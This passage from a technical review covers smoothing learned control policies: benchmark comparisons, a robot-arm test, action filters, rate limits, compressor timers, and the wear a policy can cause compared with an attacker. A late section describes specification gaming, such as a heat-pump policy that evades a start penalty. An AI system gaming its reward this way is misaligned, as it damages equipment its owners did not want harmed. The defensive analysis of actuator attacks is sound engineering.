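| PPO, ant | 1.464; 1,411 | 0.127; 2,973 | LipsNet++: 0.266; 2,297 |
| PPO, hopper | 1.162; 2,658 | 0.222; 3,002 | ASAP: 0.441; 2,780 |
| PPO, lunar lander | 0.209; 221 | 0.194; 227 | LipsNet++: 0.144; 135 |
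| PPO, pendulum | 0.469; −218 | 0.343; −184 | CAPS: 0.421; −175 |
| PPO, walker | 1.682; 3,510 | 0.407; 4,071 | ASAP: 0.490; 3,754 |
| SAC, ant | 2.286; 3,656 | 0.557; 4,251 | ASAP: 1.383; 3,588 |
| SAC, hopper | 1.507; 2,656 | 0.259; 3,046 | ASAP: 0.655; 3,014 |
| SAC, lunar lander | 0.424; 276 | 0.196; 278 | ASAP: 0.248; 276 |
| SAC, pendulum | 0.984; −149 | 0.291; −149 | CAPS: 0.376; −177 |
| SAC, walker | 1.268; 4,189 | 0.419; 4,714 | ASAP: 0.795; 4,466 |

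CATS was smoothest in nine of the ten cases. The most striking result was for the ant with PPO, where the score fell by 91 per cent and the return more than doubled. The return rose so much partly because ordinary PPO started from a low baseline, less than half of ordinary SAC's return. CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP also raised PPO's return on the ant, to between 1,873 and 2,807, so smoothing seems to help PPO learn this task whichever method is used.

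CATS also added the least training time, about 20 per cent, compared with 29 to 84 per cent for the other methods. It has only one setting to choose. But the comparison favoured CATS because Ahn and colleagues tuned it and LipsNet++ for each task, while they ran CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP with settings from the earlier ASAP paper.

### The robot-arm test

Ahn and colleagues also trained policies with ordinary PPO, CAPS and CATS to control a Franka arm from camera images. In one task, the arm had to bring its hand near a target and keep it there for a second, and in the other, it had to place a cube on a table. The reward contained no smoothness penalty. For each method and task, they chose the policy that did best in simulation and ran it on a real arm without further training.

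| Test on the real arm | PPO | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed within 5 cm of the target (36 attempts) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Stayed within 10 cm (36 attempts) | 3 | 18 | 26 |
| Smoothness score, reaching | 6.104 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| Placed the cube (10 attempts) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Smoothness score, placing | 0.977 | 0.094 | 0.088 |

Both smoothing methods removed most of the jitter, which let the arm stay near its target far more often. The difference between CAPS and CATS is much less certain, because each result comes from a single trained policy, CAPS was smoother at reaching, and the cube results differ by one attempt. None of the policies was accurate, although in simulation all three methods had come within 5 centimetres of the target in at least 88 per cent of attempts.

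The test supports the claim that a temporal penalty can be enough on a real machine, but the 2020 drone flights suggest otherwise. On the drone, the smoothness score was about seven times as high with the temporal term alone as with both terms, and a higher score means less smooth control. The weight of the penalty, the lack of a ramp or the drone's stronger vibration could explain this, but nobody has flown a drone with CATS to check. In the simulated noise tests on the walker with PPO, CATS was smoother than CAPS at low noise but less smooth at high noise.

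### Comparisons by other groups

Each of these methods looks best in the paper that introduced it. The researchers know their own method well, choose the tasks, and usually spend more effort tuning it than the methods they compare it with. ASAP, PAVE and CATS also come from the same laboratory at Kyung Hee University, so their papers are not independent checks on one another.

CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP appear in three of the comparisons, all of which include SAC on the walker and the hopper. The table shows how much each method changed the smoothness score relative to ordinary SAC in the same paper. Negative numbers mean smoother commands.

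| Method and task | Kwak and Hwang | Ahn and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS, walker | −1% | −7% | 0% |
| CAPS, hopper | −7% | −18% | −8% |
| L2C2, walker | +4% | −15% | +21% |
| L2C2, hopper | +4% | −17% | +3% |
| Grad-CAPS, walker | −26% | −29% | −22% |
| Grad-CAPS, hopper | −31% | −40% | −30% |
| ASAP, walker | −30% | −37% | +2% |
| ASAP, hopper | −42% | −57% | −10% |

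ASAP ranked first among these four in both papers from the laboratory that developed it. In a comparison by Ko and colleagues at the Korean institute KAIST, it had little effect on the hopper and none on the walker, even though they took its settings from the ASAP laboratory's PAVE paper. PAVE slightly raised the walker's score in their comparison, whereas it had cut the score by about a third with TD3 in the PAVE paper. Grad-CAPS, which none of the three groups had developed, had the most consistent effect.

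The ranking also changes with the algorithm. CAPS barely affected the walker with SAC, but with PPO it cut the smoothness score by about 70 per cent in both papers that tested it. This is probably because, as Ko and colleagues explain, a smoothness term has little influence if its gradient is small next to the task gradient. SAC's task gradient grows with the scale of the rewards, while many PPO implementations rescale the rewards, so the same λ can be strong in one algorithm and weak in the other.

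Much of the apparent difference between methods may therefore come from how strongly each one is applied. Ko and colleagues trained TD3 with the plain temporal penalty at 20 fixed weights from 0.05 to 1. On the ant, a weight of 0.75 gave a higher return and smoother commands than CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP, L2C2 and PAVE. On the hopper, a weight of 0.8 gave a higher return and smoother commands than CAPS at its usual setting, with a smoothness score of 0.71 compared with 1.73 for CAPS.

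The search gave the plain penalty an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of 20 weights after seeing the results, with five training runs for each weight. Even so, CAPS and PAVE were smoother on the pendulum. But the overall result agrees with the CATS experiments, in which a different group tuned a single temporal penalty and beat more elaborate methods. A tuned temporal penalty should therefore be a baseline for any new smoothing term. CATS and DAMPER both improve on that penalty in their own papers, but neither paper tests the other's method.

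Nearly all these comparisons rank methods by their commands. The researchers measured load only in the drone test, as current, and in the quadruped test, as torque and mechanical work. Neither test ran long enough for anything to wear out. None of the researchers counted reversals or added up travel, although they could have computed both from the commands they had recorded.

### When smoothing costs performance

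Smoothing barely reduces performance when the commands it removes had no use, but much more when the task needs abrupt action. Lee and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which the policy had to follow a moving point. When the point jumped back and forth in a square wave, the CAPS policy cut the corners off the wave and the return fell from −14.3 to −18.6, while Grad-CAPS kept it at −14.3.

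The same pattern appeared on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose reward depends on speed. CAPS reduced the average command change by 39 per cent and the return from 13,060 to 10,126. Grad-CAPS kept the full return but reduced the average command change by only 10 per cent. The runner apparently needed most of its rapid command changes to earn the full return.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka saw the ant lose return as they strengthened the smoothing, and they also attribute the loss to the task's reward for speed. This is consistent with the higher ant return with CATS, because moderate smoothing can help training and remove useless jitter, while stronger smoothing starts to remove useful movement. Ahn and colleagues tested temporal and spatial penalties on the hopper and walker and found similar returns at moderate smoothness. At the smoothest levels, the temporal penalty preserved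 much more of the return, probably because it leaves the policy free to respond to changes in state that lie off the plant's usual path.

Sudden changes in the target are particularly hard to handle smoothly. When a pilot moves the stick, the drone's observation jumps, and a policy without memory has to respond at once or respond less. It can't spread the response over several steps, because it has no record of how much of the response it has already made. Training it to keep consecutive commands similar therefore makes it less responsive to the pilot, which may be one reason the CAPS policies tracked less accurately than Neuroflight.

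High return and smooth commands can also require entirely different behaviour. The XPENG humanoid, for example, failed more often with a smoothing term in the loss than without one. To find where smoothing starts to remove useful movement, a designer has to train policies at several smoothing strengths and compare their task results, because choosing by smoothness score alone would have favoured the hopper with a return of 317.

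## Filters and limits between the policy and the actuator

Penalties and smoothing terms change what the policy learns, but they don't guarantee how it will behave after training. A fixed rule between the policy and the actuator applies to every command, including those issued in conditions that training didn't cover. Each rule limits some kinds of movement and allows others, so the right choice depends on how the actuator wears.

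### The first-order filter

An action filter smooths the command before the actuator receives it. The first-order version mixes each new command with the filter's own last output:

y_t = b · y_(t−1) + (1 − b) · a_t

Here a_t is the policy's command, y_t is the command that reaches the actuator, and b is a number between 0 and 1. At b = 0 the filter does nothing, and a larger b smooths more.

Suppose the policy alternates between +1 and −1 at every step. The output soon alternates too, between +g and −g. Since each output has the opposite sign to the last, g = −b · g + (1 − b), and so

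g = (1 − b) / (1 + b)

Now suppose the command rises by 1 at every step. The output rises equally fast but lags by d steps, so that t − d = b · (t − 1 − d) + (1 − b) · t. Solving for d gives the delay:

d = b / (1 − b)

Published values of b differ widely. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2023), in *Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild*, used b = 0.2 to smooth the target joint angles of a four-legged robot. They report that the filter made the motion significantly smoother and helped the policy transfer from simulation to the robot. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, used b = 0.8 on a skid-steer loader, a 5-tonne construction machine that their policy balanced on its two front wheels. After the wheel of their pendulum cart broke, Xu and Tran added a filter with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, which corresponds to b = 0.967 at 100 commands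 a second.

The table shows how much of a command's size gets through each filter, depending on how quickly the command varies.

| Machine | b | Alternates every step | Repeats every 10 steps | Repeats every 50 steps | Delay of slow commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 0.2 | 67% | 95% | 100% | 0.25 steps |
| Skid-steer loader | 0.8 | 11% | 34% | 87% | 4 steps |
| Pendulum cart | 0.967 | 1.7% | 5.5% | 26% | 29 steps |

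The robot's filter removes a third of the fastest jitter and almost nothing slower. The cart's filter is much stronger. Before the wheel broke, the voltage jumped from −6.5 to +9.1 volts, and this filter would have let it rise only to −5.7.

The delay in seconds depends on the control rate. Four steps take 0.08 seconds at 50 commands a second and 0.008 seconds at 500. At the higher rate, the filter also lets through motion ten times as fast, so a designer can't copy b from one robot to another without comparing their control rates.

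For a command that alternates at every step, filtering reduces actuator travel in proportion to the command's size, to 67 per cent of the unfiltered value with b = 0.2 and 11 per cent with b = 0.8. If the command sets a motor's torque, heat in the windings falls with the square of the command's size, to 44 and 1.2 per cent. Fatigue damage at m = 3 falls with the cube, to 30 and 0.14 per cent. The number of reversals stays the same because the output still changes direction at every step, so gear teeth cross their backlash just as often, though with less force.

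Filters also let large, slow swings through. To lift the loader onto two wheels, a separate policy drives it backwards at full speed, then forwards, then backwards again. A filter with a delay of four steps would barely weaken commands that last so long, and the drivetrain would still have to reverse a 5-tonne machine. Yang and colleagues note that the filter on their four-legged robot limited the frequency of the commands but not their magnitude, so they added a loss term that keeps each joint's target angle close to its measured angle. The joint's torque is proportional to the gap between the two angles, so the term discourages high torque even when the command changes slowly.

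### How the filter's delay can destabilise the loop

A late correction responds to an error that has since changed. If the plant is swinging and the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, it pushes the plant in the direction the plant is already moving. A delay of four steps is a quarter of a cycle for a swing that takes 16 steps, but only a fiftieth for one that takes 200. The filter is therefore most dangerous when the controller has to respond quickly.

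The filter's delay adds to those of the sensor, computer and motor. In the gain example, the controller with a gain of 9.5 remains stable with a delay of up to 16 steps. Adding a filter with b = 0.8 reduces that limit to 13. If the machine had a delay of 15 steps, the filter would make a stable loop unstable, and the actuator would oscillate more than without the filter.

### Training with the filter

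A policy trained without a filter learns to control an actuator that responds immediately. In the gain example, adding a filter with b = 0.8 to the controller with a gain of 100 makes the actuator keep pushing after the plant has reached its target. The plant overshoots by 48 per cent of the original deviation and oscillates several times before it settles.

Training with the filter in the simulator lets the policy adapt, either by learning a lower gain (this plant doesn't overshoot at gains below about 5.5) or by starting to brake before the plant reaches the target.

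To brake at the right time, however, the policy needs the filter's last output as an input. Suppose the plant is on target and the actuator should stop. If the filter's last output was +0.2, the policy has to command −0.8, because 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the last output was −0.2, it has to command +0.8. The sensor reading is the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only the reading can't give the right command in both. The observation lacks the Markov property because it doesn't contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. Adding the filter's last output to the observation restores the property.

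Li and van Kampen (2025) say in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* that a single network might need the filter's state as an input. They avoid this extra input by dividing the controller into two networks. The first sets a target for how fast the aircraft's nose should pitch up or down, and the second moves the control surface to achieve it. The filter sits between them, so the second network receives the filtered target directly.

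In practice, a policy can sometimes manage without the filter's output as an input. Xu and Tran used their filter both in training and in the laboratory, but the observations they list are only the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and rotation speed. The cart's speed gives some indication of the voltage the motor has been receiving. The filter wasn't enough for a successful swing-up, however. Only one of the filtered policies they tried on the real cart worked, and its training had also varied three properties of the simulated motor.

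The evidence on adding a filter after training is mixed. Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved inconsistently when used with neural-network controllers, so they smoothed the policy itself instead. Li and van Kampen, citing earlier work on a drone, say that filtering a trained policy can cause oscillations that don't die out.

The gain example shows how this can happen. With a gain of 100 and a delay of one step, the plant oscillates indefinitely. Adding the filter changes its motion to

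x′ = (1 + b) · x − x₋₁

where x₋₁ is again the previous deviation. The solution is an oscillation of constant size for every b between 0 and 1, so no setting of the filter can stop it. At 100 commands a second, b = 0.8 slows it from about 17 cycles a second to 7. The actuator travels about 80 per cent less, which would reduce wear, but the plant swings as widely as before.

The loader is a counterexample, because Lorentz and colleagues could run their balancing policy on the machine without a filter, and adding one afterwards improved its behaviour. They don't explain the improvement, but several features of the training probably helped the policy tolerate the extra delay. The reward penalised large commands and abrupt changes, the simulator included the delays of the real hydraulics, and the policy received its own recent commands as input. A 5-tonne machine also falls slowly. Yang and colleagues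 also changed their filter late, using a stricter one on the real robot, but it delayed slow commands by only about 0.02 seconds more. A late change to the filter thus seems less risky when the policy is already smooth and the extra delay is short compared with the time the machine takes to move.

A different risk is that removing a filter used in training will let much larger alternating commands reach the actuator. With b = 0.8, a policy has to alternate its command by 0.9 to make the actuator alternate by 0.1. If nothing in training discourages such large commands, the policy may learn to issue them, and without the filter they would reach the actuator at nine times their filtered size.

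### Testing a filter on a simulated biped

*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested what a filter contributes during training. Cassie, a human-sized two-legged robot, learned to walk, run and jump in simulation and then did so in reality. A Butterworth low-pass filter with a 4 Hz cut-off, a standard design that leaves slow signals almost unchanged, smoothed the policy's commands. The policy received a two-second record of the robot's inputs and outputs, from which it could infer the filter's state.

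For the test, the researchers trained two policies from scratch to jump on the spot, one with the filter and one without, and kept all other settings the same. The policy without the filter still learned to jump, but its motion jittered and its return levelled off much lower.

They argue that without the filter, a designer would have to give smoothness more weight in the reward. If that weight is too large, the robot may learn to stand still and never discover how to jump. They base this warning on their experience with tuning, and the comparison didn't include a policy with a higher smoothness weight. It is plausible, though, because Seyde and colleagues saw action penalties stop simulated robots from learning to move.

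The reward settings also limit what the test shows. The reward normally included a term for keeping consecutive commands similar, but its weight was zero in the first stage of training for the jump. It rose to 10, more than three times its usual value, in the later stages. In that first stage, the reward still favoured low torque, low joint acceleration and soft landings, but without the filter nothing acted directly on changes in the command. The result therefore shows that a filter is better than no direct smoothing, but not that it is better than an action-rate penalty.

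Li and colleagues keep both the filter and the smoothness rewards because the filter acts only on the commands, while the rewards apply to the motion of the whole robot. The filter removes fast changes from the commands, which protects the motors from wear caused by a jittery signal, but the robot can still oscillate, for example when a joint moves at high speed. The rewards favor low torque, acceleration and impact whatever the cause of the motion, so they also discourage hard landings that a smooth signal can produce.

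### Rate limits, deadbands and hold times

Other fixed rules act on the size or timing of each change instead of its frequency. A rate limit caps how far the actuator's command can move in one step. A deadband holds the last command until the policy's output differs from it by more than a set amount. A hold time blocks further changes for a fixed period after each one.

The table compares their effect on actuator travel over 100 steps, once each pattern has settled. The rate limit is 0.1 per step, the deadband is 0.1, and the hold time is 10 steps.

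| Policy's command | No rule | Filter (b = 0.8) | Rate limit | Deadband | Hold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05, alternating every step | 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| ±1, alternating every step | 200 | 22 | 10 | 200 | 18 |
| ±1, alternating every 50 steps | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rate limit doesn't affect the small tremor, because the tremor's changes are exactly as large as the limit allows. It limits the sudden jumps that shock gears and cause surges of current. It protects valve packing less, because it doesn't cap the number of reversals or the total travel over a day.

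A rate limit also delays the command, and the delay grows with the size of the move. In the gain example, a limit of 0.05 per step makes the controller with a gain of 100 overshoot by half the original deviation, because the actuator can't stop pushing in time. As with a filter, a policy trained with the limit can learn to allow for the delay if its input includes the actuator's present command.

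Li and van Kampen build the rate limit into training instead. They derive the largest permitted change per step from what the actuator can physically do, and a multiplier automatically increases the smoothness penalty while the policy exceeds that limit. In simulated flight, combining this training with the filter gave smoother control and better target tracking than using neither. But the trained policy can still exceed the limit in unfamiliar conditions unless its output is also limited.

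Unlike the rate limit, the deadband removes the small tremor completely, including its reversals, and leaves full-scale jitter untouched. It suits a valve whose packing wears because the policy responds to sensor noise, provided the noise moves the command by less than the deadband. It doesn't protect a gearbox from a bang-bang policy.

A deadband can also cause a slow oscillation. Suppose the plant needs a constant command to offset a steady disturbance, such as heat lost through a wall, but the actuator is holding a value that is 0.05 too high. The deviation grows until the policy's command differs from the held value by 0.1. The actuator then jumps to a value that is 0.05 too low, and the deviation starts to grow the other way. In the gain example with a gain of 9.5, the actuator moves about every 21 steps, or nearly five times a second at 100 commands a second. This movement never stops,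 although its travel is only about a twentieth of the small tremor's in the table.

Of these rules, only the hold time limits the number of changes, and so the number of reversals, for every pattern of commands. But the controller can't respond while the hold lasts. On a drone or a walking robot, even a tenth of a second without control could cause a fall. The rule is more practical for rooms and tanks, which change slowly.

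When a command stays at each extreme for 50 steps, as in the last row of the table, all of these rules let the full movement through.

### Hysteresis and minimum running times

Equipment that can only be on or off needs a rule that converts the policy's output into on/off commands. Hysteresis works, as in a thermostat. If the machine starts when the output rises above 0.6 and stops when it falls below 0.4, jitter smaller than the gap can't switch it back and forth.

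Hysteresis doesn't limit the number of starts. A policy that jumps between 0 and 1 crosses both thresholds every time. Widening the gap between the thresholds doesn't help, because the policy's output already covers the whole range.

Xu and Tran met the same problem when they switched between two policies, one to swing the pendulum up and another to balance it. They warn that poorly designed switching can cause chattering, which wears the actuator and can destabilise the system. They made the balancing policy harder to leave than to enter, which lengthened the time between switches without imposing a fixed minimum.

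Minimum on and off times do limit the number of starts. If a compressor has to run for at least T_on minutes and then rest for at least T_off minutes, it can start at most

60 / (T_on + T_off)

times an hour. Danfoss's minimum run of two minutes would allow almost 30 starts an hour if the rest were very short. To keep within its maximum of 12, the compressor also needs a rest of at least three minutes. With Bitzer's minimum run of five minutes and an equal rest, the maximum is six. A timer enforces this limit whatever the policy has learned, and an intruder who could change only the policy's commands couldn't exceed it either.

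The timer therefore limits wear from starts, but like the hourly allowance for air compressors, it lets the policy use every permitted start. At six starts an hour, a compressor would make 52,560 starts a year, and a contactor rated for 100,000 operations would reach that number in less than two years. To make the equipment last longer, a designer could add a daily allowance or penalize each start in the reward. The timer also doesn't limit speed changes while a variable-speed compressor is running.

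The policy's inputs should include the time remaining on the timer, for the same reason they should include a filter's state. Without that input, the policy can't distinguish a stop command that will take effect now from one that will take effect in four minutes. The timer also requires the policy to plan further ahead, which is why Luo and colleagues left the number of chillers to a set of written rules.

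### A conventional controller between the policy and the actuator

When the policy only chooses setpoints for a PID controller, the engineer can tune that controller to adjust how strongly the actuator responds to noise in the controlled measurement. The policy can also run much more slowly. A policy that updates a room's setpoint every 15 minutes makes at most 96 setpoint changes a day, although the PID loop may move the valve many times between updates.

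*Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* (2025) compares direct control with setpoint control in two simulated buildings from BOPTEST, one heated by a heat pump and the other by warm air. The policies were trained with PPO, DQN and A2C (an algorithm related to PPO), and the baseline was a conventional PI controller (PID without the derivative term).

| Result | Policy chooses setpoints | Policy commands actuators |
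|---|---|---|
| Reduction in discomfort | More than 99% | More than 80% |
| Increase in energy cost | 4.8–5.0% | 1.8–3.2% |

The policies that chose setpoints also needed 48 to 79 per cent fewer training steps. Over 14 days, the standard deviation of the actuator commands was 38 per cent lower with setpoint control.

That last figure suggests gentler control, but a standard deviation, like a histogram, doesn't depend on the order of the commands, so it doesn't show how often they changed. Travel and the number of starts, calculated from the same commands, would show that.

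Setpoint control also leaves some of the policy's jitter in place, because the PID controller passes setpoint jumps on to the actuator. On a legged robot, whose joints are often stiff, a small tremor in the target angle can cause a large tremor in torque. Wang and colleagues' filter acts on the target angle before it reaches the joint controllers. In a building, a rate limit on the setpoint would serve the same purpose, and its delay would be easier to tolerate because rooms respond slowly.

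## The same gap in the specification, with and without an attacker

A timer that limits a compressor to six starts an hour has the same effect on a badly trained policy as on an intruder who sends commands in its place. This suggests that a learned controller can wear out its actuator through the same gap in the plant's specification that a saboteur would use. A learned controller has two specifications. The reward describes what the policy should achieve, and the operating envelope describes which commands the plant accepts. A saboteur has no interest in the reward, so any gap shared with the controller must be in the envelope.

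### Two objectives within one envelope

Let u_t be the actuator's command at step t, scaled from 0 to 1. A typical envelope requires, at every step,

0 ≤ u_t ≤ 1 and |u_t − u_(t−1)| ≤ d

where d is the largest permitted change. To check a command, the plant needs to know only that command and the one before it. Damage depends on the whole history of commands:

D = D(u_1, u_2, …, u_T)

D could be travel, the number of starts or the sum of fatigue damage. If R is the total reward for the task and c is the cost of one unit of damage, the owner, the learner and the attacker want different things from the same set of permitted histories:

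- the owner wants the largest R − c · D
- a learner whose reward leaves out wear looks for the largest R
- an attacker who stays within the envelope looks for the largest D

Let D_max be the most damage that any permitted history of commands can do. Neither the learner nor the attacker can exceed it. If a learned policy ruins a valve with permitted commands, D_max must be at least that large, and an attacker with the same access could do at least as much harm. But a learned policy that causes little wear gives no information about D_max, because more damaging histories may not have increased its reward.

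In some machines, the harm a command does also depends on earlier damage. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, models the remaining integrity M of a simulated body as

M_(t+1) = M_t − w(a_t, M_t) / κ

where w is the wear from activity a_t and κ is that body's resistance to wear. Since w depends on M_t, the same activity can do different amounts of harm to a new body and a worn one. A fixed limit on each command makes no such distinction.

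### A valve limited to 5 per cent a second

Suppose the valve from the earlier example may move at only half its former speed, or 5 per cent of its range per second. A full stroke, from closed to open or back, then takes 20 seconds, and the limit still permits daily travel of

0.05 × 86,400 = 4,320 full strokes

or 2,160 complete open-and-close cycles.

A stricter speed limit would reduce this total but would have a serious drawback. The table compares it with a separate limit on travel, for an owner who wants at most 20 strokes a day.

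| Limits on the valve | Greatest travel in 24 hours | Time for a full stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a second | 4,320 strokes | 20 seconds |
| 0.023% a second | 20 strokes | 72 minutes |
| 5% a second, and 20 strokes in any 24 hours | 20 strokes | 20 seconds |

A valve that takes 72 minutes to close is useless in most emergencies. The original speed limit may be right for its purpose, such as preventing a pressure surge, but the envelope has no limit on the valve's total movement.

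The designer then has to decide what happens when the valve has used up its allowance. If the valve freezes, the plant may lose control of a flow at the wrong moment, and an attacker could use up the allowance to cause this. A safer design would raise an alarm, hand control to a slower conventional controller, and exempt emergency shutdowns from the limit.

### How much damage a learner does when wear has no price

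If the reward doesn't penalise damage, a learner will cause any amount of it for a tiny gain in reward, even though damage isn't its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The owner cares about several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so giving up a little of one always allows a little more of another. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the learner could trade some of that attribute for a higher reward.

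For example, let q be the quality of control and l the remaining life of the actuator. Suppose neither can be negative, q² + l² is at most 100, and the owner values q + l. The owner's best choice is about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. A learner rewarded for q alone ends at q = 10 and l = 0, for a total of 10. An attacker who wants to minimise l also ends at l = 0. In this model, the learner damages the actuator as much as the attacker does, even though the learner's reward does not depend on l.

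Real actuators often don't fit the model, because extra movement improves control only up to a point. Moving a drone's motors as violently as possible would make it crash, and in the water-tank example the learner gains almost nothing by wearing out the valve. The theorem therefore explains why a policy may wear out an actuator where fast control raises the score, but it doesn't predict that learned policies will generally come close to D_max.

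Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an owner can do better by revising the reward as the attributes it leaves out change. At a plant, an engineer could read the travel counter every month and raise the penalty on movement if the total is too high. The policy can't easily make this correction itself because, as Maass points out, a machine can't learn how fast it wears without wearing itself out.

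A real-time strain signal may partly replace that knowledge. In Maass's simulations, a care robot that received such a signal stayed in certified service for 323 months, compared with 51 without it. The signal grew with the load of each activity and the damage already done. A real motor would need sensors to provide a similar signal, and the designer would still have to decide how the controller should respond.

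### What counts as a fault in the specification

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines *specification gaming* as an agent's exploitation of the difference between the literal reward and the designer's intention. The heat-pump policy that avoided the start penalty by lowering its command almost to zero fits this definition. Much of the jitter in trained networks doesn't, because it earns no extra reward, as Ahn and colleagues showed with their smoothed policies.

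Whether such jitter is still a specification problem depends on the definition. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) uses a narrow one, in which a reward is misspecified if optimising it doesn't lead to the outcome the user wants, so failure to optimise a good reward is a different problem. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification, along with the reward. Under that definition, nearly any fault in a trained controller is a specification problem, so calling jitter one is hard to refute but gives little help in deciding what to fix.

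The narrow definition is more useful to an engineer because it separates four causes of wear.

| Cause | Example | Fault in the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward leaves out wear | Simulated humanoid trained without smoothness and effort penalties | Yes |
| The reward prices wear through a loose proxy | Heat pump that counts as on above 0.1% of capacity | Yes |
| The reward prices wear properly, but the algorithm misses the best policy | Possibly the heat-pump policy trained with PPO | No |
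| Training leaves out noise or delay | Small aircraft that oscillated in flight but not in the simulator | No |

Each of these controllers could work its actuators hard with commands that its limits allowed. An envelope with a suitable limit on total wear would have capped the damage whatever the cause, so the envelope was too loose in all four cases. Only the first two causes are faults of the reward.

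### Loose proxies for wear

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tests nine flawed proxy rewards and sorts such flaws into three types. In misweighting, the reward covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. An example would be a penalty per compressor start that is far below the start's real cost. In ontological misspecification, the reward uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as command changes in place of gear fatigue. In scope misspecification, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area, as with the soccer robots' torque penalty, which covered the knees but not the hips.

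A charge for wear can also cancel itself out. Designers often add a shaping term to a reward to help the policy learn faster. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* explains, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a term of the form

F = γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

never changes which policy is best, whatever function φ the designer chooses. Here s′ is again the next state and γ the discount factor. Suppose a designer sets φ to −w · D, where D is the valve's travel so far. If D′ is the travel after the step, then

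F = −w · (D′ − D) + (1 − γ) · w · D′

The first part penalizes each unit of new travel by w. The second part adds a reward of (1 − γ) · w for that unit at this step and every later one. After discounting, these rewards add up to exactly w, so they cancel the penalty. To make the policy gentler, the designer has to use a penalty that is not cancelled in this way.

### Telling the causes apart

The same behaviour can come from a bad reward or from bad training. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows this on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal worth 10 points and avoid two pits. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. Jueng changed the pits from a penalty to a reward and trained the agent ten times with each value. Because the grid is small, he could also calculate the best policy exactly.

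| Reward for a pit | Value of going to the goal | Value of going to a pit | Best policy | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.38 | about 4.0 | Go to the goal | Go to a pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Go to a pit | Go to a pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

With a pit reward of 5, the agent kept falling into the nearer pit, which ended the attempt before it had properly explored the route to the goal. The reward function still favoured the goal, so the fault was in the exploration. Above a pit reward of about 7.8, the reward function favours the pit, so the agent was optimising it correctly when the pit reward was 20. Jueng admits that he first mistook the exploration failure for reward hacking.

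Nobody can calculate the best policy for a chemical plant this way, but a simpler test is to score a gentle controller, such as a well-tuned PID loop, in the simulator with the full training reward. If it scores higher than the learned policy, training has missed a better solution. If it scores lower, the reward favours the learned policy's harsher behaviour, at least over that particular alternative. For the heat-pump policy that kept cycling, the result depends on whether the published energy figures are for the whole house or per square metre.

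The engineer can check for the fourth cause by adding realistic noise and delay to the simulator and seeing whether the jitter appears. Bøhn and colleagues reproduced their aircraft's oscillation in simulation by lengthening the delay.

The causes can also overlap. In the gain example, an action cost in the reward would lower the gain, and so would sensor noise in the simulator if other disturbances were small. Correcting either would have prevented most of the jitter, so blaming only the reward or only the simulator would be misleading.

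### Where the comparison with an attacker fails

The learner damages the actuator as a side effect, so a better reward or a smoother policy can reduce the damage. These changes alter which commands the policy chooses, but the plant still permits the same commands, so D_max stays the same. An attacker who replaces the policy, or sends commands directly to the actuator, can still use the damaging commands that the policy learned to avoid.

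Unlike learners, attackers may also need to avoid detection. According to *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021), a stealthy attack has to keep the plant within its normal range of operation, so it causes smaller but persistent harm, while an open attack can do more harm quickly but doesn't last long. Nothing in a learned policy's reward favours concealment, so the policy may swing a valve where operators can see it. Its jitter may therefore be worse than what a careful attacker would risk on the same plant.

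A limit enforced after the controller applies to both. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, calculate how far such limits should go. They consider plants that follow

x_(k+1) = F · x_k + G · u_k

where x is the plant's state, u is the set of commands, and F and G are fixed matrices. They first find an ellipsoid that contains every state that permitted commands could reach. They then tighten the limits until the ellipsoid no longer overlaps with a set of dangerous states, while keeping it as large as possible so that the plant loses little performance. In an example with two actuators, this reduces the largest command by about 3 per cent for one and 28 per cent for the other.

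The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker changed the commands, because false sensor readings, a hacked controller and a compromised connection all act through the same limited actuator. A faulty learned policy also acts through it, although Kafash and colleagues don't discuss one. They tested the method in simulation, including on a line of vehicles travelling close together.

The method protects against dangerous states, such as an overfull tank, but can't be applied directly to wear, because a valve's total travel, unlike its position, has no maximum and can only increase. If each step permits a movement of d, total travel can reach any level D after D/d steps, so only a per-step limit of zero would keep it below a fixed level forever. To restrict wear, the plant needs a limit on travel or starts over a period, as in the valve example, and a maintenance plan for what happens after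 that.

The table compares the protection that different measures offer.

| Measure | Policy's own jitter | Manipulated sensor readings | Attacker bypasses or replaces the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for wear in the reward | Can reduce it | Helps if it makes the policy less sensitive | No protection |
| Smoothness term in training | Can reduce it | Weakens the response to fast, small errors | No protection |
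| Filter in the same software as the policy | Reduces fast jitter | Weakens the response to fast errors | Protects only if the attacker can't get round it |
| Separate limit at the actuator | Caps the kind of wear it counts | Same cap | Same cap, if the attacker can't change the limit |

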